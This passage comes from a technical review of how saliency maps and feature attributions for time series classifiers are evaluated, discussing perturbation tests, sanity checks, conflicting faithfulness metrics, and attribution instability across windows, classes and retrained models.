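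They instead use several replacement values and average the results. The values are zeros, standard noise, the mean of the dataset, the mean at each time step and channel, and random draws around each of those means. For heartbeats that start at the same point, the mean at each time step is probably the most realistic, because it replaces the real beat with an average one.

Replacement values are then discarded if the attribution method does not beat a random ranking by at least 15% when they are used. On the synthetic data, only zeros and the two means remained, and the differences between methods became much clearer. For one Transformer, feature ablation (occluding single values) had an $A_{\text{top}}$ of 0.619, compared with 0.433 for a random ranking.

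The filter is convenient but somewhat circular, because it removes the results in which attributions look no better than chance. The remaining averages therefore cannot show that a method is no better than chance. It would be safer to choose the replacement values before looking at any attributions, for instance by checking that random replacements don't push every recording into one class. Ablation's good results here are also unsurprising, since it ranks features by the effect of replacing them, which is what the test measures.

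### Randomising the network

An older kind of test alters the network instead of the recording. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map which explains a trained network should change when the network loses what it has learned. In the parameter-randomisation check, they replaced the weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the map with the original at each stage. In a second check, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

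"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized a network's weights and compared the maps before and after, using rank correlation, with and without the signs, and two measures of visual similarity. Maps from the plain gradient changed substantially. Maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same even when every weight was random, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network at all. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost at once.

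These checks were useful in exposing maps that mostly redraw the input. Researchers then began to use them to rank methods, and later work found them unsuitable for that. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that pure noise gets an excellent result. One of the visual measures, the structural similarity index, contains the factor

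$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps in a small patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of independent random numbers have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero, and the check counts low similarity as success. Gradients of deep networks are often noisy, which may be part of the reason they did so well.

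A faithful map should sometimes stay similar after a network's weights are randomised. If the lower layers ignore part of the input, the output can't respond to that part whatever weights the upper layers have, so a correct map leaves it blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Many networks also have connections that carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers in such a network, its raw class scores remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so a map that changed completely would have been misleading. They started from the observation that guided backpropagation fails the randomisation check but beats several gradient methods in tests that remove parts of the image.

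Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, trace some of the failures to the choice of task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a trained and an untrained network may both respond to it, and a method that highlights it for both may be right. They built tasks in which the two networks should differ. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network had to name the digit and another the added shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that each network needed, and both maps differed from an untrained network's map.

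The same confusion could easily arise with ECGs, because the sharp peak of each heartbeat stands out from an almost flat line and would probably dominate the saliency map of an untrained network too. A researcher could follow Yona and Greenfeld's design by training one network to detect a heart condition and another to detect electrical noise in the same recordings, then checking whether the map moves from the heartbeat to the noise.

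## Whether faithfulness tests agree on the better explanation

On time series, different faithfulness tests often rank different saliency maps as best, and a single test can give very different results for two classes in the same dataset. Someone who thinks each prediction has one correct attribution can therefore use these tests to choose between conflicting maps only when the tests agree on the best one.

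### Scores that depend on the predicted class

Baer and colleagues applied the degradation score to four public datasets. The score is the gap between the results of removing the least relevant time steps first and removing the most relevant first. They trained two networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, and computed saliency maps with five attribution methods. They then replaced up to half of each series with zeros, random noise, local averages or other values, and compared the scores for each class.

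On the FordA engine recordings, the occlusion maps of InceptionTime had an average score of 0.205 with zeros as the replacement, one of the better results for that dataset. Baer and colleagues also report an adjusted score, which subtracts half the gap between the class averages. It was −0.001. They sampled equally many recordings from each class, and for two classes of equal size the adjusted score is simply the lower of the two class averages, $D_0$ and $D_1$:

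$$\frac{D_0 + D_1}{2} - \frac{|D_1 - D_0|}{2} = \min(D_0, D_1)$$

So one class must have averaged about zero and the other about 0.41. The overall figure of 0.205 describes neither.

The replacement values with the highest average scores usually also had the largest gaps between classes. This is partly arithmetic, because if one class's score stays at zero, the gap equals the other class's score and the average equals half of it, so both rise together.

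Baer and colleagues suspect the gap arises because some replacement values resemble one of the classes. In the two-window model, replacing either window of the input (0, 0) with zeros leaves the input unchanged, so every saliency map for that prediction, correct or random, gets a degradation score of zero.

The study did not test this hypothesis directly, for example by checking which class the networks assign to a series made up entirely of replacement values. But replacing time steps with constants between −2 and 2 gave some indirect support. On both sets of engine recordings, 0.5 often gave the best adjusted scores, and negative constants often gave negative adjusted scores. These differences would be surprising if the score depended only on the quality of the map.

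Baer and colleagues recommend reporting each class separately and using several replacement values that push the prediction towards different classes. Using several values matters most for a default class such as "normal". At (0, 0), only a replacement that adds the pattern can change the label.

### Planted patterns and perturbation scores

Those datasets have no known correct explanation, so the gap between classes could come from the test or from the saliency maps. To separate the two, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) built eight synthetic datasets for *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* Each recording has 150 time steps of noise and one pattern at a random position: a raised level, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. In four datasets the pattern is twice as tall in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other four it is twice as long,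 at 60 steps instead of 30.

ResNet and InceptionTime were at least 90% accurate on all of these except one pulse dataset, where InceptionTime reached 72%. The researchers explained both networks with the gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion. They gave each saliency map a degradation score and a planted-feature score. The planted-feature score was the area under the precision-recall curve, rescaled so that a random ranking gets zero.

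The planted-feature score was higher for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, while the degradation score was higher for class 0 in six. In five datasets, which class had the better maps depended on the test used. Within each dataset and class, the rank correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

In the detailed results, the tests disagree about methods as well as classes, and the disagreement about methods is what matters for choosing an explanation. The table gives ResNet's scores on the sine waves of different heights, with zeros as the replacement values.

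| Method | Planted-feature score, class 0 | Degradation score, class 0 | Planted-feature score, class 1 | Degradation score, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.26 | −0.07 |
| Occlusion | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

For class 1, occlusion scored best on both tests, followed by the gradient and then integrated gradients. For class 0, integrated gradients had the best degradation score but the worst planted-feature score. With zeros as the replacement, the same method scored best on both tests in 14 of the 32 combinations of network, dataset and class, and different methods did in the other 18. If the best method on each test were picked at random from the three, the two would match in about 11 combinations.

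The conflict over classes also depends heavily on the network. The average degradation score was clearly higher for class 0 on all the pulse, sine and trend datasets with ResNet, but higher for class 1 on five of the eight datasets with InceptionTime. The main result of six in eight combines the two networks, so it probably reflects ResNet's behaviour more than a general property of perturbation tests.

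Baer and colleagues conclude that one score measures how sensitive the model is to the marked steps, while the other measures how well the map locates the pattern. Both scores vary by class, so the researchers also conclude that the attribution methods really do perform better on some classes than on others.

They add that a network may legitimately use only part of a pattern, such as its start and end. The results for raised levels of different lengths fit this reading. InceptionTime labelled every test recording correctly, yet all three methods scored slightly or clearly worse than a random ranking for class 1. The two edges are enough to tell a 60-step level from a 30-step one, but a map that marked only the first and last steps of the 60-step level would have a recall of 1 in 30.

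The planted mask has a further problem in datasets where the classes differ only in pattern length. To recognise class 0, a network has to detect that the pattern stops after 30 steps, so the noise that follows is part of the evidence. A faithful map might mark that noise, but the planted-feature score would count it as an error. This could be one reason the planted-feature scores were usually lower for class 0.

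In those datasets, the perturbation test also replaced 30 steps in class 0 but 60 in class 1. This difference cannot explain the whole conflict, because the test replaced 60 steps in both classes for the results in the table above.

### Six properties and nine methods

Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, tested nine attribution methods for six properties. They tested five of the properties with two convolutional networks and six public datasets, and the sixth, localization, with recordings of tool use. One of the methods, Grad-CAM, weights the activations of a network's last convolutional layer by their gradients and stretches the resulting map to the length of the series. Guided Grad-CAM combines that map with guided backpropagation.

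| Property | What a good map does | Did well | Did poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanity | Changes when the network's weights become random | Gradient, integrated gradients, LIME, KernelSHAP | Layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM |
| Faithfulness, single steps | Marks steps whose replacement lowers the class probability | Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients |
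| Inter-class sensitivity | Differs between the most and least likely classes | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients, guided backpropagation |
| Robustness | Hardly changes when the input changes slightly | Layer-wise relevance propagation, Grad-CAM, KernelSHAP | Gradient, LIME, SmoothGrad |
| Intra-class stability | Marks similar features in recordings of one class | Guided Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad, LIME, KernelSHAP |
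| Localization | Marks the labelled segment | Grad-CAM | Layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients |

No method did well on all six scores, and the scores were almost uncorrelated. The 2025 journal version of *Don't get me wrong* uses five metrics and also finds that no method does well on all of them. *XTSC-Bench* (2023), a benchmark of eleven explanation methods, found that the methods could improve on every property it measured, and its scores diverged more on series with several channels.

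Two versions of the faithfulness test give conflicting results. One replaces the individual time steps with the highest attributions, and the other replaces a connected stretch around the step with the highest attribution. Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM did best on the first version but scored comparatively low on the second. This conflict is more serious than low correlations between different properties, which aren't a problem in themselves. For example, a map can be robust because it doesn't depend on the network, so robustness and faithfulness needn't go together.

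Löffler and colleagues suspect that the second version suits only datasets whose important features are clustered together. The scores also depended on how the network was trained, even between networks with nearly the same accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, tended to improve the scores for single steps, while penalties on large weights tended to improve the scores for connected stretches.

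One proposed procedure checks the properties in order. Faithfulness and sanity come first, because a map that fails either may not describe the model at all. Sensitivity and robustness come next, followed by stability and localization, which mean little if the map is unfaithful. On the FordB engine recordings, this procedure kept the gradient and LIME but rejected integrated gradients because its maps for different classes were too similar.

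Baer and colleagues' first study also used FordB, but its degradation scores rank the two methods in the opposite order. With zeros as the replacement values, the gradient averaged −0.02 for ResNet and −0.07 for InceptionTime, while integrated gradients averaged 0.04 and 0.09. The two studies used different networks, so their results do not strictly contradict each other, but an engineer with engine recordings could reasonably follow either study and choose the method that scored worse in the other.

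Löffler and colleagues also included a random map in their comparison. It passed the sanity check, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument about noise, and scored 0.57 for single-step faithfulness on FordB. Löffler and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the other methods' faithfulness scores less reliable.

### Averaging over perturbations and classifiers

Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2023), in *Robust Explainer Recommendation for Time Series Classification*, try to overcome such conflicts by averaging. Their framework, AMEE, replaces the highest-ranked part of each series in several ways, measures how much accuracy falls for a committee of "referee" classifiers, and averages the losses over replacements and referees. This gives each saliency map an "explanation power" from 0 to 1. In one example, a random map gets 0 and an oracle map of the known pattern gets 1. The map built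 into the MrSEQL classifier gets 0.90, a LIME map of the ROCKET classifier gets 0.56, and a GradientSHAP map of a ResNet gets 0.06.

Averaging makes sense when each test is a noisy measurement of the same quantity. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a single way of replacing values cannot always separate good saliency maps from bad ones, especially when the data are hard to classify, and that a single referee classifier may be biased. Using several replacement methods and several referees gave rankings that agreed better with the planted patterns and with experts. *Robust Evaluation of Attribution Methods for Explainable Time Series Classification* (2025), a doctoral thesis on the same framework, also reports high agreement on synthetic datasets and on selected real ones.

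The agreement is good evidence that AMEE finds parts of a signal informative about the class. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because the referees need not include the classifier that a map explains. The ResNet map that scored 0.06 may accurately explain a network that relies on unusual features of the signal.

When tests measure different things, the winner can depend on how much weight each test gets. Infidelity in the two-window model is an example. Suppose the test removes both patterns with probability $w$, and otherwise removes one of them at random. The infidelities of the Shapley and occlusion coefficients are then

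$$\text{INFD}_{\text{Sh}} = 0.2025\,(1 - w), \qquad \text{INFD}_{\text{occ}} = 0.81\,w$$

The average ranks occlusion higher if $w$ is below 0.2 and Shapley values higher if $w$ is above 0.2. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of $w$, which neither the model nor the recording determines.

An average can also hide why a result is poor. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2023) applied AMEE to recordings of people jumping, and the best method, a version of SHAP, scored close to a random map. Perhaps none of the maps was good, or perhaps a map did well under some replacements and badly under others. Reporting the scores for each replacement and referee separately would show which.

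The practice is spreading to single predictions. *Unified Time Series Explanations via Amortized Optimization and Instance-level Multi-Expert Knowledge Distillation* describes a system that computes several saliency maps for each recording and selects the one with the highest combined score for faithfulness and robustness. The system could therefore select a less faithful map because it is more robust. That may suit a monitoring display but not an investigation of a misdiagnosis.

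### Opposite rankings by construction

The experiments don't show whether the tests would agree if researchers ran them carefully enough, but Shanklin and colleagues prove that some would not. They call two faithfulness tests rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, there are two explanations of the same output that the tests rank in opposite orders.

In the example, a model has a score of 20 when all four of its features are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign different attributions to the features. The sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests use the two features that each explanation ranks highest, while the infidelity test removes one feature at a time.

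| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | First and second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Second and third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation does best on each test. The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but when only its top two features are kept, the score is only 1. The scores have no sampling error, so more careful measurement would not make the tests agree. The model does not behave strangely either, since its score never falls when a feature is added.

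To locate the differences, Shanklin and colleagues write each test in the same form. Let $e$ be the explanation, $x$ the input and $s$ the class score. A test chooses comparisons $\omega$, each with an altered input, from a distribution $\nu$. It assesses the model's response to each comparison with a rule $\ell$, and combines the assessments with an aggregation rule $\mathcal{A}$:

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big]$$

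Infidelity compares the input with versions that have random amounts subtracted, assesses each predicted drop by its negative squared error, and averages the results. Comprehensiveness makes a single comparison, removing the chosen features from the input and measuring the drop in score. Faithfulness correlation replaces random sets of features and computes the correlation, across sets, between the actual drop and the sum of the set's attributions.

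Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight tests this way without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The formula covers only tests that query a fixed model, so it excludes ROAR, which retrains the model.

### Incomplete specification or invalid measurement

Shanklin and colleagues argue that these differences arise because "faithfulness" is not fully defined. A doctor could take a marked P-wave to mean that the diagnosis depends on the P-wave, that the P-wave alone would produce the diagnosis, or that the P-wave accounts for a certain share of the score. Which reading is right, and therefore which test is right, depends only on the purpose of the explanation.

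Other researchers treat the disagreement as evidence that some tests are bad measures. Shanklin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Miquel Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which concluded that some tests "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also cite a 2020 study by Richard Tomsett and colleagues, which applied reliability checks from psychology to tests of saliency maps and found that the tests did not measure the same notion of fidelity. Serramazza and colleagues take a similar view of robustness and sparsity scores, which cannot even show whether a map is better than a random one. They consider tests based on a drop in accuracy more reliable.

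Shanklin and colleagues reply that each of their reconstructions reproduces its original test exactly, so the tests define different quantities instead of measuring one quantity with different errors. This is only partly convincing, because two poor estimates of the same quantity also have different formulas, and one could reproduce both exactly. For example, if a cardiologist wants to know whether the diagnosis would stay the same without the P-wave, replacing the wave with zeros and replacing it with an average beat are two ways to answer the same question. If they disagree, at least one is wrong. Shanklin and colleagues allow for this when they say that the choice of replacement value can either define a different quantity or add error to an estimate of the same one.

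A practical way to separate the two kinds of disagreement is to fix the claim and check whether the conflict remains. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness then stop conflicting, because only one of them tests the claim. But a degradation score that is zero for every map of a default class is useless whatever the claim, as is a faithfulness test that gives blurred maps better scores without querying the network. Both views therefore seem right about some of the evidence, and Baer and colleagues' results probably include both kinds of disagreement.

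Defenders of a single correct attribution can accept this, since they already have to specify the baseline and the averaging rule. But they can no longer use a general faithfulness score to decide which attribution is correct, because choosing a test means choosing what the attribution should measure.

### How far a stated use narrows the choice

Shanklin and colleagues examine a case in which the law states the purpose of an explanation. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values, which divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among the factors. The notice then lists the factors with the largest shares.

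A notice should help applicants see where they fell short, so the reference should be someone who only just qualified, not an ideal customer. The bank's procedure allows this, although its published example uses a much more favourable profile.

Interactions between factors are harder to explain. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to the risk score, but only when they occur together. A missed payment adds 3 by itself, and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values give the two interacting factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payment and the recent applications. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

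Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case, but it has the same weakness as occlusion. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so both score zero. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat interactions, even though the purpose of the notice is set by law.

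## Whether explanations survive a change of window, class or training run

Another way to check an explanation is to change something that seems irrelevant and see whether the explanation stays the same. An engineer can shift the window that a classifier reads, ask for the saliency map of a different class, or retrain the network with a new random seed. If the map changes, the attribution method may be at fault, but the change may also be correct, because the recording contains redundant evidence or the retrained network uses different evidence.

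### Shifting the window

Monitoring systems often cut a long recording into overlapping windows and classify each one separately, so the same heartbeat can appear in several saliency maps. Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, tested whether such maps agree. They used five public single-channel datasets: Power Demand, Wine, Italy Power Demand, Two Lead ECG and Mote Strain. They placed each series at the start, middle or end of one channel in a four-channel frame two thirds longer than the series, and filled the rest of the frame with random noise. The noise carries no information about the class, so one would expect the map to move with the series.

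They trained three networks on all three positions: an LSTM (a recurrent network that reads the series step by step), a temporal convolutional network and a Transformer. They computed maps with integrated gradients, feature ablation and feature permutation, which shuffles values between recordings. To compare two maps, they ranked the time steps of the original series by importance and computed Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

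A second test moved the series to a different channel instead of a different time. The table gives the lowest and highest average τ over the five datasets and three attribution methods.

| Network | Series shifted in time | Series moved to another channel |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.48 to 0.95 | 0.45 to 0.97 |
| Temporal convolutional network | −0.03 to 0.48 | 0.07 to 0.68 |
| Transformer | −0.11 to 0.32 | 0.04 to 0.54 |

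The LSTM maps agree best because, as Balestra and colleagues found, they put most of the importance on the last time steps of the frame, wherever the series was. A map can evidently be stable but useless. On Power Demand, for example, the permutation maps had a τ of 0.94, but their highest-ranked cells included at most 4% of the series.

A low agreement score can also overstate how much the maps differ. For the Transformer on Wine, τ was −0.11, but the highest-ranked cells in the ablation maps still covered about 95% of the series in every position. The maps reliably separated the series from the noise and differed only in how they ranked time steps within the series. That difference would matter a lot to someone who wants to know which part of a heartbeat the network used, but little to someone who only wants to know which channel it used.

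For the channel test, Balestra and colleagues trained separate networks on the original and rearranged data, so a changed map could come from either the attribution method or the new training run. Yet for the convolutional network and the Transformer, agreement was higher in the channel test than in the time test for all 30 combinations of network, dataset and method. The time test shifted the series within one network, so differences between training runs cannot explain the low agreement between windows.

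### When a new window should change the map

Balestra and colleagues accept that new context can change the size of an attribution, and only ask that the relative importance of the shared time steps stay the same. Even that is too strict when the new context contains redundant evidence. Suppose a classifier's score is

$$s = \max(a, b) + 0.6c$$

and the first window contains the patterns $a$ and $c$, both with strength 1, but not $b$. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are 1 for $a$ and 0.6 for $c$. If the window then shifts to include $b$ with strength 1, $a$ and $b$ share the credit and get 0.5 each, while $c$ still gets 0.6. The order of $a$ and $c$ has reversed, although neither pattern has changed and both maps are correct.

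This reason for differing maps does not apply to the padded frames, where the only new context is noise. But a network trained on three fixed positions could learn a somewhat different detector for each, and then a faithful map should differ between positions. One could test this by replacing the same piece of the series in each frame and comparing the changes in class score. If the scores change equally while the maps differ, the difference probably comes from the attribution method. Balestra and colleagues compared the maps only with each other and with the location of the series, so their results don't show whether the network or the attribution method is responsible.

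### Asking about another class

A map of the predicted class should help explain why the model chose that class over the others, but it doesn't if the map of the second most probable class looks the same. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, propose a test for this and apply it to photographs. They compute a map for each of the two most probable classes, take the top 5% of pixels in each map, and measure what fraction the two sets share. A method passes if the median overlap is significantly below 50%.

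The test covered five variants of Grad-CAM, including the original, on four image networks. Grad-CAM passed on DenseNet but failed on ConvNeXt, ResNet and VGG. Score-CAM and Grad-CAM++ did best, with Score-CAM failing only on VGG and Grad-CAM++ only on ResNet. The 50% limit is lenient, since two random sets of 5% would share only about 5% of their pixels. A random map would pass easily, so failing the test is much more informative than passing it.

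With DenseNet, all five methods passed when they used the activations of the last convolutional layer, but four of the five failed when they used the final normalisation layer. The network and its predictions were the same in both cases, so at least some of the overlap comes from which layer the method uses. Williamson and colleagues also retrained DenseNet with five seeds on another dataset, and all the methods passed every time, so passing did not depend on one particular training run.

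Their own method, also called CASE, removes what the classes have in common. Let $\gamma_u$ be the gradient of the score for class $u$ with respect to the activations of a late layer, and $\bar\gamma$ the average gradient for the three classes that the network most often confuses with $u$. CASE subtracts the part of $\gamma_u$ that points in the same direction as $\bar\gamma$:

$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \frac{\langle \gamma_u, \bar\gamma \rangle}{\lVert \bar\gamma \rVert^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

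Suppose two classes have raw scores $a + 5c$ and $b + 5c$. Their gradients with respect to $(a, b, c)$ are (1, 0, 5) and (0, 1, 5), so both maps mark $c$ most strongly, although $c$ cannot affect which class scores higher. With the second class as the only contrast, the formula turns the first gradient into about (1, −0.96, 0.19), which is close to the gradient of the difference between the scores, (1, −1, 0). The shared term $5c$ causes the same problem as Srinivas and Fleuret's function $g$, which changes every raw score equally without changing the probabilities.

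CASE passed the overlap test on all four networks. On DenseNet and ResNet, removing the 5% of pixels that CASE ranked highest lowered the network's confidence about as much as removing those ranked highest by the other methods. On VGG, removing the top pixels from LayerCAM and Score-CAM lowered confidence significantly more, by 0.154 and 0.147 compared with 0.132 for CASE. Williamson and colleagues reasonably suggest that removing evidence shared by several classes can lower confidence more than removing evidence that sets one class apart.

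Sometimes two classes should have the same map. In a classifier with two classes, the probabilities sum to 1, so anything that raises one lowers the other by the same amount:

$$\nabla p_{\text{normal}} = -\nabla p_{\text{faulty}}$$

With two classes, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values computed from the probabilities also only change sign when the explained class is switched. A map of absolute values therefore looks identical for both classes, whatever the network does. Many ECG and engine datasets have only two classes, so the overlap test is uninformative for unsigned maps on those datasets.

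### Class-specific maps for time series

*Class-Specific Explainability for Deep Time Series Classifiers* (Doddaiah, Parvatharaju and colleagues, 2022) addresses classifiers with several classes, where evidence for one class may also support another. In the paper's example, fur is evidence of an animal but doesn't help to choose between a cat, a dog, a fox and a wolf. The paper's method, DEMUX, learns the masks for all classes together. It replaces time steps with values from real recordings, some similar to the input and some very different, and tracks all the class probabilities. During training, it penalises time steps that matter both to the predicted class and to another class, with a larger penalty if the other class is more probable. Other penalties keep the masks small and smooth and the predicted probabilities close to the original ones.

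The researchers compared DEMUX with nine other methods on five datasets and two networks. They measured how much the map of the predicted class overlapped with the maps of the other classes, and scored each method's ranking of time steps by inserting and deleting the steps in order. On ECG5000, a set of heartbeats in five classes, DEMUX and LIME both had a ranking score of 0.78 with the first network, but LIME's maps overlapped by 29.9% and DEMUX's by 0.24%. LEFTIST had a better ranking score, 0.84, with an overlap of 22.5%.

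Dynamask, which learns a mask for one class at a time, had less overlap than DEMUX in six of the ten combinations of dataset and network, though its ranking scores were usually lower. On the Trace dataset with a recurrent network, DEMUX had a ranking score of 0.25, while SHAP had 0.92. Doddaiah, Parvatharaju and colleagues (2024) later extended the comparison to seven datasets in *Explaining deep multi-class time series classifiers* and again reported that DEMUX outperformed the nine alternatives.

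The low overlap is weak evidence about the classifier, because DEMUX is trained to produce it. Suppose a network separates three heart conditions by whether one peak is low, medium or high. The peak is the evidence for every class, so faithful maps of all three should mark it. A method that removes shared time steps from the maps would have to leave out the peak or mark something less important. A map of locations cannot show the height of the peak, which is what distinguishes the classes here. Changing that height and recording all three class probabilities would show its effect directly.

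### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Retraining replaces the model itself. Let $L(f)$ be the error of a model $f$ and $L^*$ the lowest error any model of the chosen kind achieves. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best:

$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon = \{f : L(f) \le L^* + \epsilon\}$$

Its size depends on the tolerance, which the researcher chooses.

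*An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study, trained 100 small networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 recurrent networks on news articles. The networks for each dataset were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. The researchers kept those within 5% of the best accuracy and compared explanations only where two networks predicted the same class. The networks' output probabilities were nearly indistinguishable, but with most attribution methods their explanations ranged from similar to very different. Müller and colleagues conclude that an explanation of one model cannot be used to explain another, however similar their accuracy.

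They also checked how much of the variation was sampling noise. For KernelSHAP and LIME, the default number of samples in a popular software library was too low for many of the networks, and some networks needed up to twelve times as many samples as others. An engineer who chooses the number of samples for one network can therefore get unstable explanations after retraining, even if the new network uses the same evidence.

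### No single ranking fits two models that disagree

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no feature ranking can have all of these properties when equally good models disagree:

- Faithful: if a model gives feature $j$ a larger attribution than feature $k$, the ranking puts $j$ above $k$.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model in the set.
- Full: the ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties. The paper's word is "complete", but this has nothing to do with attributions summing to the change in score.

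The proof takes four lines. Suppose two equally good models $f$ and $f'$ rank two features in opposite orders:

$$\phi_j(f) > \phi_k(f), \qquad \phi_k(f') > \phi_j(f')$$

A full ranking must put one feature above the other, say $j$ above $k$. Because the ranking is stable, it also puts $j$ above $k$ for $f'$. But a ranking faithful to $f'$ must put $k$ above $j$, which is a contradiction. If $k$ comes first instead, the same argument applies to $f$.

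Unlike Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which limits what an attribution can tell us about one model, this theorem assumes that each model's attributions are right and rules out a single full ranking for a whole set of models. Someone who believes that each prediction has one correct attribution can accept it, since different models should have different explanations. But it is a problem for anyone who trains one model and reports its ranking as a fact about the disease or the machine.

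Caraker and colleagues also explain why such pairs of models are common. If two features are interchangeable in the data, we can take any model and swap the inputs it reads them from. The new model is just as accurate, but the attributions of the two features are swapped. This works for two ECG leads that carry the same information, but less well for two time steps, because a convolutional network with two time steps swapped is generally no longer convolutional. For time steps, we have to train several models and check whether their rankings conflict.

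### How common the instability is

To estimate how often rankings conflict in practice, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They ranked each model's features by average absolute SHAP value. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of correlated features, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about the order. By this rule, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, including 35% of those with fewer than 20 features and 93% of the rest.

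Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models are too few to detect many borderline pairs. But a dataset counts as unstable if it has even one unstable pair, which can arise by chance. They calculate that a pair whose true rate of disagreement is only 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold. If a dataset had 20 such pairs that varied independently, there would be a 79% chance of at least one crossing it. This may account for some of the difference between small and large datasets.

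Correlation makes the ranking of two features unstable only if they are also of similar importance. In a set of 32,581 loans, the rankings within three groups of correlated features were stable because one feature in each group was clearly more important.

In an appendix on time series, Caraker and colleagues simulated five series in which each value depends partly on the previous one, derived 30 features from them with rolling windows, and trained 50 boosted-tree models. Eight (27%) of the 30 pairs of features from the same series were unstable. The least stable pair, a raw value and its five-step average, had a correlation of 0.996 and changed order in 51% of comparisons between two models.

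The paper attributes this to correlated features, but features from the same series changed order less often (9.2% of comparisons on average) than features from unrelated groups of series (13.9%). Many of the unrelated features may have had almost no importance, which would make their order arbitrary. The experiment also used tree models and hand-made features, so it is only indirect evidence about a deep network that reads a raw ECG.

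The survey ranks features by their importance over a whole dataset. Caraker and colleagues argue that explanations of single predictions are at least as unstable on average, but this does not follow. Suppose every model diagnoses the same half of the patients from lead V1 and the other half from lead V2. Each patient's explanation is stable, but the two leads have nearly equal importance overall, so small differences between models can reverse their ranking.

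Their simulation of loan decisions is better evidence about single predictions. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason given would have depended on which of 25 models produced the explanation. The applicants had five correlated types of income, and the main reason most often switched between two of them, salary and bonus.

### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up the full ranking. Their method, DASH, trains $M$ models, averages the SHAP importances and reports a tie when the models do not settle the order of two features. To decide this, they divide the average gap between the features by its standard error:

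$$Z_{jk} = \frac{|\bar\phi_j - \bar\phi_k|}{\hat\sigma_{jk}/\sqrt{M}}$$

Here $\hat\sigma_{jk}$ is the standard deviation of the gap across models, and a value below 1.96 counts as a tie. In synthetic data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models cut the rate of ranking changes from 18.7% to 3.7%.

The number of models needed grows quickly when two features are nearly equal. For two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98, the paper's formula gives about 120 models as the number needed to bring the rate down to 5%. In the experiment, the rate was 30% with 25 models and zero with 50, but there were only 50 models in total, so the zero may simply mean that every average used all of them. Since $Z$ tends to grow with $M$ whenever there is any real gap, a tie means that the available models were not enough to determine the order. It doesn't show that the features are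 equally important.

A more serious objection is that the average describes a family of models, while a patient's diagnosis came from one of them. Suppose the early and late patterns in a recording both have strength 1, and the baseline is zero. The table shows three models that all give this recording a score of 1.

| Model | Shapley values, early and late | Score without the early pattern | Score without the late pattern |
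|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(a, b)$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| $a$ | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $b$ | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |

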